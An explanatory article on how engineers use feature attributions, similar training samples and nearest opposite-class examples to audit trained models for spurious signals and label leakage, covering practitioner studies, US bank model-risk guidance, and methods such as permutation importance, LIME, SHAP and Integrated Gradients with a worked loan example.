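# Using explanations to debug a trained model: important features, similar samples and nearest opposite-class examples

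## What is an engineer checking when she asks whether a model's reasons make sense?

A machine learning model is a program whose rules are learned from examples rather than written by a programmer. To predict which borrowers will default, a bank collects past loans and their outcomes, then uses an algorithm to fit a formula that connects the details of a loan to its outcome. The formula may predict well but rely on something that nobody at the bank would accept as a reason. Engineers therefore often inspect a finished model before it goes into use. They pick individual predictions, compute an explanation for each, and compare it with what people who know lending would expect. These explanations are called post hoc because they come from a finished model that wasn't built to be readable. The inspection is an internal audit of what the model has learned, which is a different job from telling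 a customer why the bank turned her down.

### What a test score measures

The past loans are the training data. Each loan is a sample, and each of its input variables, such as income or the number of missed payments, is a feature. In an image the features are pixels, and in a text they are words. The recorded outcome, defaulted or repaid, is the label. A model that sorts cases into a fixed set of classes is a classifier.

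To estimate how well a classifier will do on new cases, engineers usually split the data at random, train the model on one part and test it on the rest, called the test set. The share of test cases the model gets right is its test accuracy. This procedure is good at detecting overfitting, where a model has in effect memorised its training samples and fails on other cases. It is much worse at showing what the model learned. A random split gives both parts the same statistical make-up, so any accidental regularity in the training set that comes from how the data was collected also appears in the test set. A model that relies on this regularity therefore scores well on both.

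*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives a small example of this. The researchers trained a neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network easily sorted new pictures with the same layout, but when the researchers moved the shapes around, its accuracy fell to chance because it had learned position rather than shape. Counting white pixels would also have worked on the original data, since the moons were smaller. Because all three rules fit that data, the researchers could not have distinguished them with any number of test pictures from the same source, and needed a test set that broke the link between position and class.

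Training data doesn't specify which rule a model's makers intended it to learn. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of this problem, gives the example of a model trained to distinguish waterbirds from landbirds. The model is given labeled pictures but no account of what makes a bird a waterbird, so it can rely on a watery background if that predicts the label. When the background is easier to learn than the bird, ordinary training tends to produce a model that uses the background.

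This happens in real projects too. Geirhos and colleagues describe a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on X-rays from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and hospitals differ in how many of their patients have pneumonia. In *All I Hear is Noise*, Jouaiti and Ma (2026) trained classifiers on five collections of clinical speech recordings, using either the full recordings or only the stretches in which nobody was speaking. On TORGO, a collection used to detect the speech disorder dysarthria, one version scored 0.87 on full recordings and 0.90 on silence. The score is a weighted F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed cases and false alarms. No speaker appeared in both the training and the test set, so the test was sound by the usual standard.

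TORGO has only 15 speakers, which leaves about three for testing, so those exact figures deserve little weight. The result also does not hold everywhere. On one Parkinson's collection, the score dropped from 0.74 to 0.46 when the speech was removed. A collection of recordings from 128 people who stutter provides stronger evidence. It contains no healthy speakers, so Jouaiti and Ma had their classifier identify the recording site instead, and it scored 0.89 from silence alone. Rooms and equipment evidently leave a trace that a model can use. If patients and healthy volunteers are recorded in different rooms, that trace will predict the diagnosis.

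### Spurious signals and leakage

Engineers often find two kinds of defect in such audits. The first is a spurious signal, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no meaningful connection to the task. *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) uses the example of a hospital tag on an X-ray of a hand. The tag has no clinical bearing on the patient's age, but if one hospital supplies most of the children's X-rays, the tag predicts age very well until that hospital starts sending X-rays of adults.

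Leakage is information in the training data that will not be available when the model is in use. *Leakage in data mining* (Kaufman et al., 2012) defined it as information about the target that "should not be legitimately available to mine from". *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2022) uses the word more broadly, to include test sets that represent the wrong population and test samples that end up in the training data. The kind that matters most for an audit of explanations is what the paper calls illegitimate features. It cites a study that predicted high blood pressure partly from whether the patient was taking drugs for it. That field would be empty for a new, undiagnosed patient.

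A model can score well on a carefully separated test set while relying on information that won't be available when it is used. Hospitals, for example, finalise the diagnostic billing codes for a stay only after discharge. In *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage of Same-Admission Clinical Outcomes*, Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained three ordinary models to predict death in hospital using only these codes from 422,534 admissions. They split the data by date and kept patients from the training set out of the test set. All three models reached an AUROC of about 0.97 on the held-out admissions, which means that, given one patient who died and one who survived, each model assigned the higher risk to the one who died about 97% of the time. The codes for brain death and palliative care were among the most important to the predictions, but a doctor would have neither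 code while there was still time to act. The researchers also reviewed 92 published models that predicted an outcome within a single hospital stay and found that 37 used such codes, although the databases' documentation warns against it.

Leakage and spurious signals look alike in a test score, and *On Leakage in Machine Learning Pipelines* (2023) notes that relying on a feature recorded too late for the prediction is close to shortcut learning. In an explanation, however, they look quite different. A hospital tag looks wrong as soon as anyone notices it, whereas brain death is a very meaningful predictor of death. An engineer who asks only whether the feature is relevant will accept it, so she also has to ask when it was entered.

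Lending data contain the same problem. The American lender Lending Club published a large file of its past loans. RDocumentation, a reference site for statistical software, lists a "post charge off collection fee" among the file's fields. A charge-off is when a lender writes a loan off as a loss, so no applicant could have this fee on the loan she is applying for. *The Challenger* (2025), a credit-scoring study that uses the file, lists variables with information from after the loan was issued as its first exclusion.

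It is hard to know how common leaky features are. Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, a running list that Kapoor and Narayanan last updated in May 2024, counts 648 papers affected by leakage in the broad sense, across 30 fields. Only seven of the 41 reviews on the list mention illegitimate features. Most of the others concern errors in separating or preparing training and test data, which an explanation of a single prediction would be unlikely to reveal.

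### The three questions

*Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues, 2020), an interview study, describes the engineer as checking whether three things "make sense": the most important features, the most similar samples, and the nearest training points in the opposite class.

Suppose a model predicts that a certain borrower will default. A feature attribution scores how much each feature contributed to this prediction. An engineer might find that the branch where the borrower applied contributed more than the borrower's income. The engineer can also look up the most similar past loans, under some stated measure of similarity, and may find that they have little in common with this one apart from a data-entry quirk. The nearest opposite-class example is the most similar past loan in the other class, here a repaid one. "Opposite" can refer to the recorded label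 or to the model's own prediction, and the two differ wherever the model is wrong. If the borrower and the nearest repaid neighbour differ mainly in a field that no credit officer would consult, that field is worth investigating.

All of these are local explanations, meaning that each explains one prediction. A global explanation describes the whole model, and a common way to get one is to average the size of the feature attributions over many predictions. A feature that decides one loan in two hundred can rank near the bottom of a global explanation and still be the entire reason that loan was refused. Explaining a single loan, however, doesn't show how often the same thing happens with other loans.

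### Using a feature is not the same as finding a cause

An attribution shows which features a model uses to predict an outcome, but those features may not cause it. Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues demonstrate this in *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, using simulated data on software subscriptions in which they set the true causes themselves. Their model correctly predicts that customers who report more bugs are more likely to renew. Customers who need the product use it heavily, so they run into more bugs, report them, and renew. In the simulation, reporting a bug has no effect on renewal, and running into one makes renewal slightly less likely. A finance team can still use the model to forecast revenue, but a product team would be wrong to conclude from it that adding bugs would increase renewals.

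*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of attribution methods, argues that most methods measure associations relative to a chosen reference. It adds that the results are causal only under assumptions that researchers rarely state and that rarely hold.

*cc-Shapley* (2026) goes further, calling it an illusion that attributions can show whether a model is "correct" unless the analyst brings in causal knowledge. One reason is suppressors, features that help a model by cancelling noise in another feature. For example, a model that estimates the weight of a parcel's contents from the weights of the full parcel and the empty box will subtract the box's weight. Box weight then gets a negative score, although a heavier box does not make the contents lighter, and an engineer who expected box weight to be irrelevant could mistake a good model for a broken one.

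The objection is serious for anyone who interprets the sign or size of a score. It matters less when the engineer is only asking whether the model depends on something that will be missing or meaningless in use. To reject a billing code that is added after discharge, she needs to know when the hospital assigns it, but she doesn't need a full causal account of why patients die. She still has to learn that timing from a source other than the attribution.

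### What "sense" is measured against

The engineer is checking whether the model's reasons agree with domain knowledge, meaning what doctors know about disease or credit officers know about borrowers. Bhatt and colleagues found that organisations treat the judgment of such experts as the implicit ground truth for an explanation. No formula can determine from the data alone whether a feature is legitimate or a signal is spurious. Kapoor and Narayanan leave the first question to domain expertise, and Adebayo and colleagues do the same with the second.

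Experts can wrongly reject a model's reasons or wrongly accept them. In the subscription example, the bug reports looked like an error until somebody who knew the customers explained them. In the same simulation, the model links more advertising spend to more renewals, which seems plausible, but the true effect of advertising is zero. Sometimes an expert's knowledge supports two explanations. When Jouaiti and Ma computed attributions for one of their TORGO models, loudness ranked highest, and they suspected microphone placement and recording gain. But dysarthria itself disturbs the volume of speech, so a clinician could find the same ranking reasonable.

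In one of Ramadan and colleagues' models of hospital death, the code for a superficial injury to the cornea was the 17th most important. They guess that doctors bother to record a scratched eye only when the patient has nothing worse, which would make the code a sign of good health. The pattern would then be real, but it would come from how doctors keep records. Geirhos and colleagues add that agreement with people is not always the aim, since in medicine the hope may be that a model improves on human judgment. An explanation that surprises an expert is therefore a reason to investigate, and the expert may learn something from it.

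### A loan model to work with

A model small enough to check by hand makes the three questions concrete. It has three features. Debt (x1) and missed payments (x2) are on scales where 0 is the average of the six training loans and a negative number is below average. The third feature, x3, is a collections code, which the lender records only after a default; it is 1 if the code is present and 0 if not. The model computes a score

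f = −1.5 + 0.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 + 3·x3

and predicts default when f is above 0. The weights are stipulated for the sake of the example and do not come from fitting real loans.

| Training loan | x1 (debt) | x2 (missed payments) | x3 (collections code) | Recorded outcome | f | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | default | 2.5 | default |
| T2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | default | 1.0 | default |
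| T3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | repaid | −0.5 | repaid |
| T4 | 0.5 | −1 | 0 | repaid | −1.75 | repaid |
| T5 | −1 | 0 | 0 | repaid | −2.0 | repaid |
| T6 | −0.5 | −1 | 0 | repaid | −2.25 | repaid |

The model predicts the recorded outcome for all six loans, so the opposite class to "default" is the same four loans, T3 to T6, whether the engineer defines it by predictions or by recorded outcomes.

The prediction to explain is for another loan, A, with x1 = 1, x2 = 0.5 and x3 = 1. Its score is −1.5 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 3 = 2.25, and the model predicts default.

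## Who uses explanations this way, and at what stage?

Explanations are mostly used this way by the people who built the model, after they have trained it and before anyone relies on it. This is the main finding of Bhatt and colleagues, who interviewed about fifty people in about thirty organisations around 2019. Later studies are smaller and their findings are less consistent. Banks do the same check more formally, and US supervisors rewrote their guidance on it in April 2026.

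### Practice around 2019

Fiddler Labs, which sells software for monitoring and explaining models, led about twenty of the interviews, with data scientists in technology and finance whose teams did not yet use explanation tools. Most struggled to work out why a model did badly on certain inputs, and some hoped that explanations would help "narrow down where things are broken". One suggested that a model with sixty features might do as well with five. One organisation could measure how far each feature had drifted since training, but wanted to know which of the drifting features the model depended on. Another wanted reasons to give customers for its underwriting decisions, and a third wanted help answering customer complaints.

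In the other interviews, the researchers asked about thirty people at about twenty organisations whether they used explanations, what kind, and for whom. Machine learning (ML) engineers were the most common readers, followed by domain experts such as loan officers. The most common technique was feature attribution, usually with approximate Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the features by a rule from game theory. Nobody reported deploying a global explanation. Bhatt and colleagues list eight of the uses they heard about:

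| Industry | What the model handles | Explanation | Who reads it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | Loan repayment | Feature attribution | Loan officers |
| Insurance | Risk assessment | Feature attribution | Risk analysts |
| Content moderation | Malicious reviews | Feature attribution | Content moderators |
| Finance | Cash distribution | Feature attribution | ML engineers |
| Facial recognition | Smile detection | Feature attribution | ML engineers |
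| Content moderation | Sentiment analysis | Feature attribution | Quality-assurance ML engineers |
| Healthcare | Access to Medicare | Counterfactual explanation | ML engineers |
| Content moderation | Object detection | Adversarial perturbation | Quality-assurance ML engineers |

Five of the eight cases serve ML engineers, three serve staff who act on the model's output, and none serves customers. The researchers selected these cases, so the proportions don't show how common each use is. They call the missing audience "end users", but define the term to include anyone who makes a decision from a model's output. A loan officer fits that definition and does see explanations, so it is safer to limit the finding to customers.

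Six of the eight uses in the table are about the engineer's first question, which features were important. The Medicare project comes closest to the question about the opposite class, because it used counterfactual explanations, which are small changes to the input that would change the model's output. None of the eight involves similar samples. More than half of the organisations favoured influence functions, which estimate how much each training example affected a prediction, but only an insurer had deployed them, and it had trouble with the results.

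The engineers on quality-assurance teams also looked for the smallest change that would make a model misclassify a post or an image, called an "adversarial perturbation". If that change is large on average, the model is hard to fool, but it could still be relying on the wrong features. In all eight cases, the organisation judged its explanations by a mathematical criterion, such as completeness, which requires that the scores for all the features together account for the whole prediction. None of the organisations in the table measured whether the reader of an explanation had caught a defect.

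### A credit firm and a driver-monitoring firm

A firm that the researchers call Organization A explains credit-risk models for financial institutions. An institution's data scientists train a model until it is accurate enough. Risk analysts then stress-test it, and the staff who will use it look over its outputs. Organization A computes Shapley values, which the risk analysts review before launch to see whether the model uses the same features a person would. This check happens at the stage the engineers describe, but someone other than the model's builder makes the final judgment.

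After launch, the decision-makers can also see the scores. Bhatt and colleagues report that customer support staff can use them to tell a borrower what went into a decision, but that borrowers do not yet see them as the reasoning behind it. Organization A hopes to change that and plans to average the scores over everyone in a predicted class, so analysts can see, for instance, which feature mattered most among people the model would refuse.

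Organization B detects facial expressions in video of people driving. Its engineers use heatmaps, which overlay attributions on an image to show which regions contributed most to the model's output. When the model detects a smile, they expect the mouth to stand out. On very small datasets, the engineers could find the scenes where the model detected smiles that weren't there, and work out why. They could not do this for 100 million frames. Averaging the heatmaps did not help because a pixel, unlike the income column in a loan file, does not represent the same thing in every example. The pixel at the centre of a frame may show a mouth in one video and a steering wheel in another. The firm considered clustering the heatmaps automatically, but people would still have had to label each cluster.

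Organization B also trained a detector for raised cheeks on the same data as its smile detector. People raise their cheeks when they smile, and the cheek detector focused on the mouth. The firm considered this a fault, though it had accepted the same focus in the smile detector, so an engineer had to know what the model was for to judge the heatmap. To limit such problems, the firm trains separate models for signs such as closed eyes and yawns, then combines their outputs in a simple model of drowsiness that makes each sign's contribution easy to see.

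### Why customers did not see the explanations

The organisations gave several reasons for keeping explanations internal. Explanations often conflicted with what domain experts believed, partly because the model had picked up spurious signals, and some organisations had an expert check explanations before showing them to anyone else. Some explanations took too long to compute to be shown to customers in real time. Realistic counterfactuals were hard to find, and many methods made crude approximations or returned the nearest training point of the other class. Three organisations raised privacy concerns, because an explanation can reveal information about the model or its training data. Many organisations also had no clear way to decide what they wanted an explanation for.

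Most of these problems matter less inside the organisation. An engineer can leave a computation running overnight, and she normally has access to the training data. If an explanation exposes a spurious signal, that helps her, because she is looking for such faults. The disagreement with experts is harder to dismiss, since she has to decide whether the model or the explanation is wrong.

The study is limited evidence of general practice. Most of the twenty organisations belonged to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit membership body where three of the paper's authors worked, and its members had probably thought more about explanation than most firms. About a third of the people interviewed at the twenty organisations were executives, who may not know in detail what their engineers do. Bhatt and colleagues also give few counts, so "most organizations" could mean eleven of the twenty or nineteen.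 The paper appeared in January 2020, before large language models came into wide use.

### What later studies found

Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project in which they had used post hoc explanations. Most questions allowed more than one answer. Debugging or improving the model was a goal for 52.9% of respondents, compared with 58.8% each for understanding patterns in the data and increasing trust. Three people (8.8%) named compliance with regulations.

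Feature attribution was again the most popular technique, at 70.6%. Counterfactual explanations reached 26.5%, and training data attribution, which includes influence functions, reached 8.8%. Engineers still seem to ask about features far more often than about training examples. Research has a similar slant. Moshkovitz and colleagues used a language model to classify 617 recent conference papers on explanation, and it put about 2% of them under data attribution.

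The survey is weak evidence about industry, because 24 of the 34 respondents were academics and only six worked for companies. The intended audiences were more mixed than in 2019. Of the respondents, 61.8% intended their explanations for ML researchers and practitioners, half for experts in other fields and 29.4% for non-experts. The non-experts may have included customers, but respondents were not asked about customers separately.

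For anyone planning an audit, it is more worrying that 44.1% did not know how to check the quality of an explanation. The same proportion compared explanations with expert knowledge, which is sensible, but the engineer is also using expert knowledge to judge the model. If an attribution ranks a borrower's branch above income, either the model relies on the branch or the attribution method has misreported it, and a credit officer's surprise doesn't show which. If the engineer then switches to a method whose explanations look more natural, she may hide the defect she was trying to find.

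Organization A ran this risk when it preferred Shapley values to LIME, another attribution method, because LIME's explanations did not match human intuition. The preference may still have been right, since Bhatt and colleagues point to research showing that LIME's results vary with the random samples it draws. An engineer can test for that variation without judging whether the explanations match her intuition. In the 2026 survey, five people had not checked their explanations and assumed they were correct because they matched expectations.

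Respondents usually chose their method for convenience. Just over half (52.9%) cited ease of implementation or good documentation, 47.1% cited popularity, and 29.4% cited rigorous research. Even so, about three quarters said the explanations had helped moderately or significantly. Moshkovitz and colleagues warn that satisfied users may have been more likely to take part. They also warn that earlier research found practitioners who were enthusiastic about explanations they had misunderstood.

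Debugging seems less dominant among people who work with text. For *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), Dhaini, Müller and colleagues interviewed ten people in industry and five at universities between December 2023 and September 2024. Their most common motive for using explanations, ahead of debugging, was to justify a model's output to somebody else, such as a client reluctant to adopt a system that gave no reasons. Eight of the fifteen used SHAP, a family of methods based on Shapley values, seven used LIME, and six used gradient-based methods, which measure how the output responds to tiny changes in the input. Eleven said the methods they used did not meet their needs.

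Interviewees said that an engineer auditing a model of medical texts may not know enough medicine to judge whether the highlighted words make sense. The explanation is then of little use until a clinician looks at it too. One interviewee also wanted to see the data samples behind a wrong decision, which attributions don't provide.

In other workplaces, engineers barely use these tools. In *Do We Care About Personalization and Explainability?*, Kareem, Willemsen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 engineers, data scientists and product staff at nine news organisations, including the BBC and Der Spiegel, about their article recommendation systems. No organisation explicitly reported using explanation algorithms for any purpose. One participant guessed that the engineers on the team "probably use everything", so some may use them.

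The news engineers still investigated similar questions by hand. Some picked a few users and checked what the model recommended to them. One described looking at a user's past behaviour and then at the most similar users, which is a manual search for similar samples. Three organisations had built internal dashboards, partly so that editors could spot bad pairings of articles. At one, the recommender had linked a report of arson attacks on a synagogue in New York to an article about Holocaust Memorial Day, and editors objected that this might be inappropriate. They could see that from the output, without knowing which features had produced it.

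Few of these organisations were eager to explain recommendations to readers. One participant recalled that only one person, a student, had asked about the system in its first year. Others worried about complaints or cluttered pages, though several were open to trying explanations later. Their more pressing problems were old infrastructure, scattered data and small teams. By contrast, some of the people who told Dhaini and colleagues that explanation was a main requirement worked in finance and medicine. Both samples are small, but they suggest that the use of explanations depends heavily on how serious a wrong prediction is and on whether anyone has time to investigate it.

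### Model validation in banks

At a large US bank, someone other than the engineer who built a model is also supposed to evaluate it. The *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 11-7), issued in 2011 by the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, divided validation into three parts: evaluating the model's conceptual soundness, monitoring it on an ongoing basis, and comparing its predictions with real outcomes.

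The check on conceptual soundness comes closest to testing whether a model's reasons make sense. Validators reviewed the evidence for the developers' choice of methods and variables, and checked whether the data represented the bank's own portfolio. Where appropriate, they also ran a sensitivity analysis, changing inputs slightly to see whether the output moved by an expected amount. The supervisors wanted most of this work done by people who had no stake in the result and had the authority to challenge the developers. Validation began before a model's first use, and banks were to review each model at least once a year afterwards. If validators found serious deficiencies, the bank was to hold the model back or restrict its use until they were fixed. The data scientists in finance whom Fiddler Labs interviewed saw explanations as a way to assess soundness on individual cases.

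A validator might catch the defect in the loan model from the previous section without any explanation method. The model has only three variables, and asking when the lender records each one would expose the collections code. Changing the inputs would also point to the code, since without it loan A's score falls from 2.25 to −0.75 and the model predicts repayment. A list of variables is much less helpful when a model has hundreds of them or works directly on text. Attributions can then show the validator which inputs to ask about.

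On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7 with new guidance, SR 26-2. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps conceptual soundness as part of validation and refers directly to explanation only under that heading. The agencies accept that evaluating a model's theoretical construction may not be practical for every model, and offer "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models" as alternatives. SR 11-7 had no such phrase in its passage on conceptual soundness. The addition suits machine learning, where a model is often just a formula fitted to data, with no theory of borrowers to evaluate. But the agencies do not use the word "explainability", define an interpretability measure, recommend a method or describe a result that should count against a model.

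The OCC had previously been more explicit about explainability. In May 2022, Kevin Greenfield, one of its deputy comptrollers, listed it among four key risks of AI in testimony to Congress, according to Mondaq's *Supervisory Expectations for Artificial Intelligence Outlined by US OCC*. He meant how well a bank's own staff understand a model's outcomes and can explain them. The OCC's handbook also suggested that banks consider explainability when they assess the risks of AI models, according to Law360's *3 Ways to Limit Risks of Black Box AI in Financial Services*. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that announced the new guidance, withdrew the handbook's booklet on model risk. Banks therefore have less guidance than before on what supervisors expect of an explanation.

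The new guidance is also looser in other ways. The agencies expect it to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and they no longer ask banks to review every model each year. They still want reviewers who are independent enough to be objective, but say that the quality of validation depends on its rigour, not on how the bank organises its staff. They also say they will not criticise a bank just for departing from the guidance, although they can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

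It excludes generative AI, which produces content such as text and images, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence. The agencies call both "novel and rapidly evolving" and leave banks to choose suitable controls. Other AI models remain covered, including loan-default classifiers of any complexity. The usual explanation tools are also hardest to apply to the excluded systems. Practitioners whom Dhaini and colleagues interviewed found their standard methods infeasible for large language models because of the models' size.

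An opinion piece in American Banker, *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, objected that bankers would have to sort out many of the concerns about AI themselves. The agencies have said they will ask for public comment on how banks use AI, including the kinds of AI their guidance excludes. In July 2026, CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* still described that request as planned.

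## How are the most important features computed, and how does an engineer read them?

The new US banking guidance doesn't recommend any interpretability measure, so validators have to choose their own. Most measures in use belong to four families, all of which test how a model's output responds when its inputs change. The families differ in what they change the inputs to, and in whether they measure the effect on the model's accuracy over many cases or on one prediction.

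### Permutation importance

If a model relies on a feature, scrambling that feature should make the model worse. In *Random Forests*, Breiman (2001) used this idea to measure importance in random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees. The method works for any model that takes a table of data. *Permutation feature importance*, a page in the documentation of the machine learning library scikit-learn, describes the steps. The engineer measures the finished model's score, such as its accuracy, on a table of cases. She then shuffles one column, so that each case gets the value of some other case, and measures the score again without retraining the model. The column keeps its range and average but loses its link to the outcome. She repeats the shuffle several times, and the average drop in score is the feature's importance. She then does the same for the next column.

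The loan model has 100% accuracy on its six training loans. Shuffling x3 puts the two collections codes on two random loans, and the model then predicts default for exactly those two. Its accuracy averages 56% over the 15 possible placements, so the code's importance is 44 percentage points. One shuffle isn't enough, because in one of the 15 placements both codes return to their original loans and accuracy doesn't drop. Shuffling debt or missed payments never changes a predicted class, so both have an importance of zero.

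Debt affects the loan model's score, but never enough to move it across the threshold, and accuracy changes only when a score crosses the threshold. A measure of error based on the score itself would give debt some importance. scikit-learn's documentation warns that different metrics can produce very different rankings, especially when one class is rare, as defaults usually are. It also suggests using held-out data, because the model may have overfitted to a feature that matters on the training set but not on new cases.

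*All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (Fisher, Rudin and Dominici, 2018) divides the model's error after scrambling by its error before, instead of taking the difference. A ratio of 2 means the error doubles, and a ratio of 1 means the model doesn't rely on the feature. The ratio can't be computed for the loan model on its training loans, because it makes no mistakes on them and the division would be by zero. A badly leaking model may have a similar problem, because its error may be close to zero.

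Fisher and colleagues also stress that the result describes one model. Two models with almost the same accuracy can rely on different features. If an engineer leaves a suspicious field in the data because it has little importance, the next version of the model may rely on it.

### LIME

Permutation importance summarises a whole dataset, so it can't explain why the model refused a particular borrower. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed LIME for single predictions. They assumed that even a complicated model may behave simply in the neighbourhood of one case, and that a simple model fitted there can stand in for it. For a text classifier, LIME works as follows:

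1. It represents the document as a list of words, each either present or absent.
2. It makes thousands of variants by deleting words at random.
3. It runs the classifier on every variant.
4. It weights each variant by its similarity to the original document.
5. It selects a small number of words and fits a linear model that predicts the classifier's output from which of them are present.

The linear model's weights are the explanation. For images, LIME greys out patches of similar neighbouring pixels, called super-pixels, instead of deleting words. It needs only the classifier's outputs, so it works on any classifier, but it has to run the classifier many times. In 2016, explaining one prediction from a forest of 1,000 trees took less than three seconds on a laptop, while explaining one from an image network took about ten minutes.

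Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on classifiers trained to use at most ten features for any one case, so they knew which features mattered. LIME recovered more than 90% of them, but those classifiers were simple. If a model behaves in a complicated way even close to the case, no linear model will describe it well. The choice of components also limits what LIME can find. A model that labels sepia photographs as "retro" is responding to the colour of the whole picture, and removing patches cannot reveal that. LIME can estimate how closely its linear model matches the classifier on the variants, and an engineer should check this estimate before reading the weights.

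### Shapley values

Shapley values also explain one prediction, but they start from a rule for sharing credit. Suppose that an engineer reveals a loan's features to the model one at a time. Before she reveals anything, the expected score is the average over all loans. Each new feature moves the expected score, and she credits the feature with that movement. The size of the movement can depend on which features she has already revealed, so the Shapley value averages it over every possible order. In symbols, the value for feature i is

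φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where F is the set of all features and the sum runs over every group S that leaves out feature i. The term v(S) is the expected score when the model knows only the features in S, and |S| is the number of features in that group. The second bracket is the change from adding feature i to S. The first is the share of all orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i.

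Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, named the resulting scores SHAP values. They showed that, among all methods that explain a prediction by adding up one score per feature, only Shapley values meet three conditions. The scores must account for the whole prediction, a missing feature must get zero, and a feature's score must not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes more. Because of the first condition, the engineer can check that the scores add up to the prediction minus the average prediction.

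The formula leaves open how to compute v(S), since most models cannot run with some of their inputs missing. A common solution is to fill in the unknown features with values from other cases, without regard to the known ones. This can produce unrealistic combinations when features are correlated, but it makes the arithmetic for a linear model very simple. Each attribution is the feature's weight times the distance between its value and its average. For loan A, this gives:

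| Feature | Weight | Value for loan A | Average | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 (debt) | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| x2 (missed payments) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| x3 (collections code) | 3 | 1 | 1/3 | 2.0 |
| Sum | | | | 2.75 |

The average score of the six training loans is −0.5 and loan A's score is 2.25, so the difference is also 2.75. Lundberg and Lee use a linear model's constant term, here −1.5, as the starting point, but this is correct only if every feature averages zero. Two of the six loans have a collections code, which raises the average score to −0.5.

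The full formula gives the same answer. Revealing the collections code first moves the expected score from −0.5 to 1.5. Revealing it last, after debt and missed payments, moves the score from 0.25 to 2.25. The change is 2.0 in every order because the model just adds its features together.

The collections code therefore accounts for 73% of the total. A legitimate strong predictor could account for as much, but the high share gives the engineer a reason to start with this field and ask when the lender records the code. The percentages are easy to read here because all three scores are positive. Negative scores would partly cancel positive ones in the total. According to Bhatt and colleagues, Organization A, the credit-risk firm, avoids this by calculating percentages from the scores' absolute values and reporting the signs separately.

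### The cost of exact Shapley values

Three features form eight groups, counting the empty one and the full one. Twenty features form more than a million, and sixty form more than a billion billion. *Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) notes that exact computation is NP-hard in general, so nobody knows a fast method that works for every model. Software therefore either approximates the values or takes advantage of the structure of a particular kind of model.

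Like LIME, Kernel SHAP, one of the approximations Lundberg and Lee introduced, switches features on and off, runs the model and fits a weighted linear model to the results. LIME gives the most weight to variants that resemble the original case, whereas Kernel SHAP uses the only set of weights that recovers Shapley values. These weights are largest for variants with almost all or almost none of the features switched on. With ten features, a variant that keeps one feature gets 70 times the weight of one that keeps five. Because Kernel SHAP normally tries only a sample of the possible variants, its scores vary somewhat from run to run.

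Tree SHAP computes exact SHAP values for models made of decision trees, which are common in finance and medicine. A decision tree sends each case through a series of splits to a leaf that holds a prediction. Tree SHAP works down each tree and tracks what proportion of all feature groups would end up in each leaf, so it doesn't have to run the model once for every group. According to *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018), its running time grows with T × L × D², where T is the number of trees, L the largest number of leaves in a tree and D the depth. The formula doesn't include the number of features. For 1,000 trees with 16 leaves each and a depth of 4, the product is 256,000.

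The difference is large in practice. Lundberg and colleagues estimated that a general-purpose method would have taken almost two days of processor time to compute reliable Shapley values for one of their datasets, which has 10,745 visits by kidney patients and 333 features.

Tree SHAP comes in two versions. The path-dependent version handles an unknown feature using the number of training cases that went down each branch. The version Sarpong and Commey call interventional fills in unknown features from a reference set of real cases. The two give different scores when features are correlated, so an engineer should record which one she used.

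The second version can still be slow. According to *WOODELF-HD* (2026), part of the time the popular shap package needs for it grows with the number of cases multiplied by the size of the reference set. Explaining 100,000 loans against 1,000 reference loans would involve 100 million pairs. The time newer algorithms need grows with the sum of the two numbers instead, which here is 101,000. *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (2026) speeds up the first version. On an ordinary processor, it was faster than the original algorithm on all 12 benchmark models, with a median speedup of 3.84 times. For models of this kind, computing time is now rarely a good reason to explain only a few predictions.

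### Integrated Gradients

Neural networks allow another shortcut, because standard software can quickly compute their gradients, which measure how much the output changes for a tiny change in each input. But a gradient alone can mislead. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, which suggests that the input doesn't matter, even though increasing it from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1.

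Their method, Integrated Gradients, adds up gradients along a straight line from a baseline input to the actual one. The attribution for feature i is

(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

where x is the input, x′ is the baseline and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In the example, the slope is 1 along the first half of the line and 0 along the second. The average slope is 0.5, the distance is 2, and the attribution is 1, as it should be.

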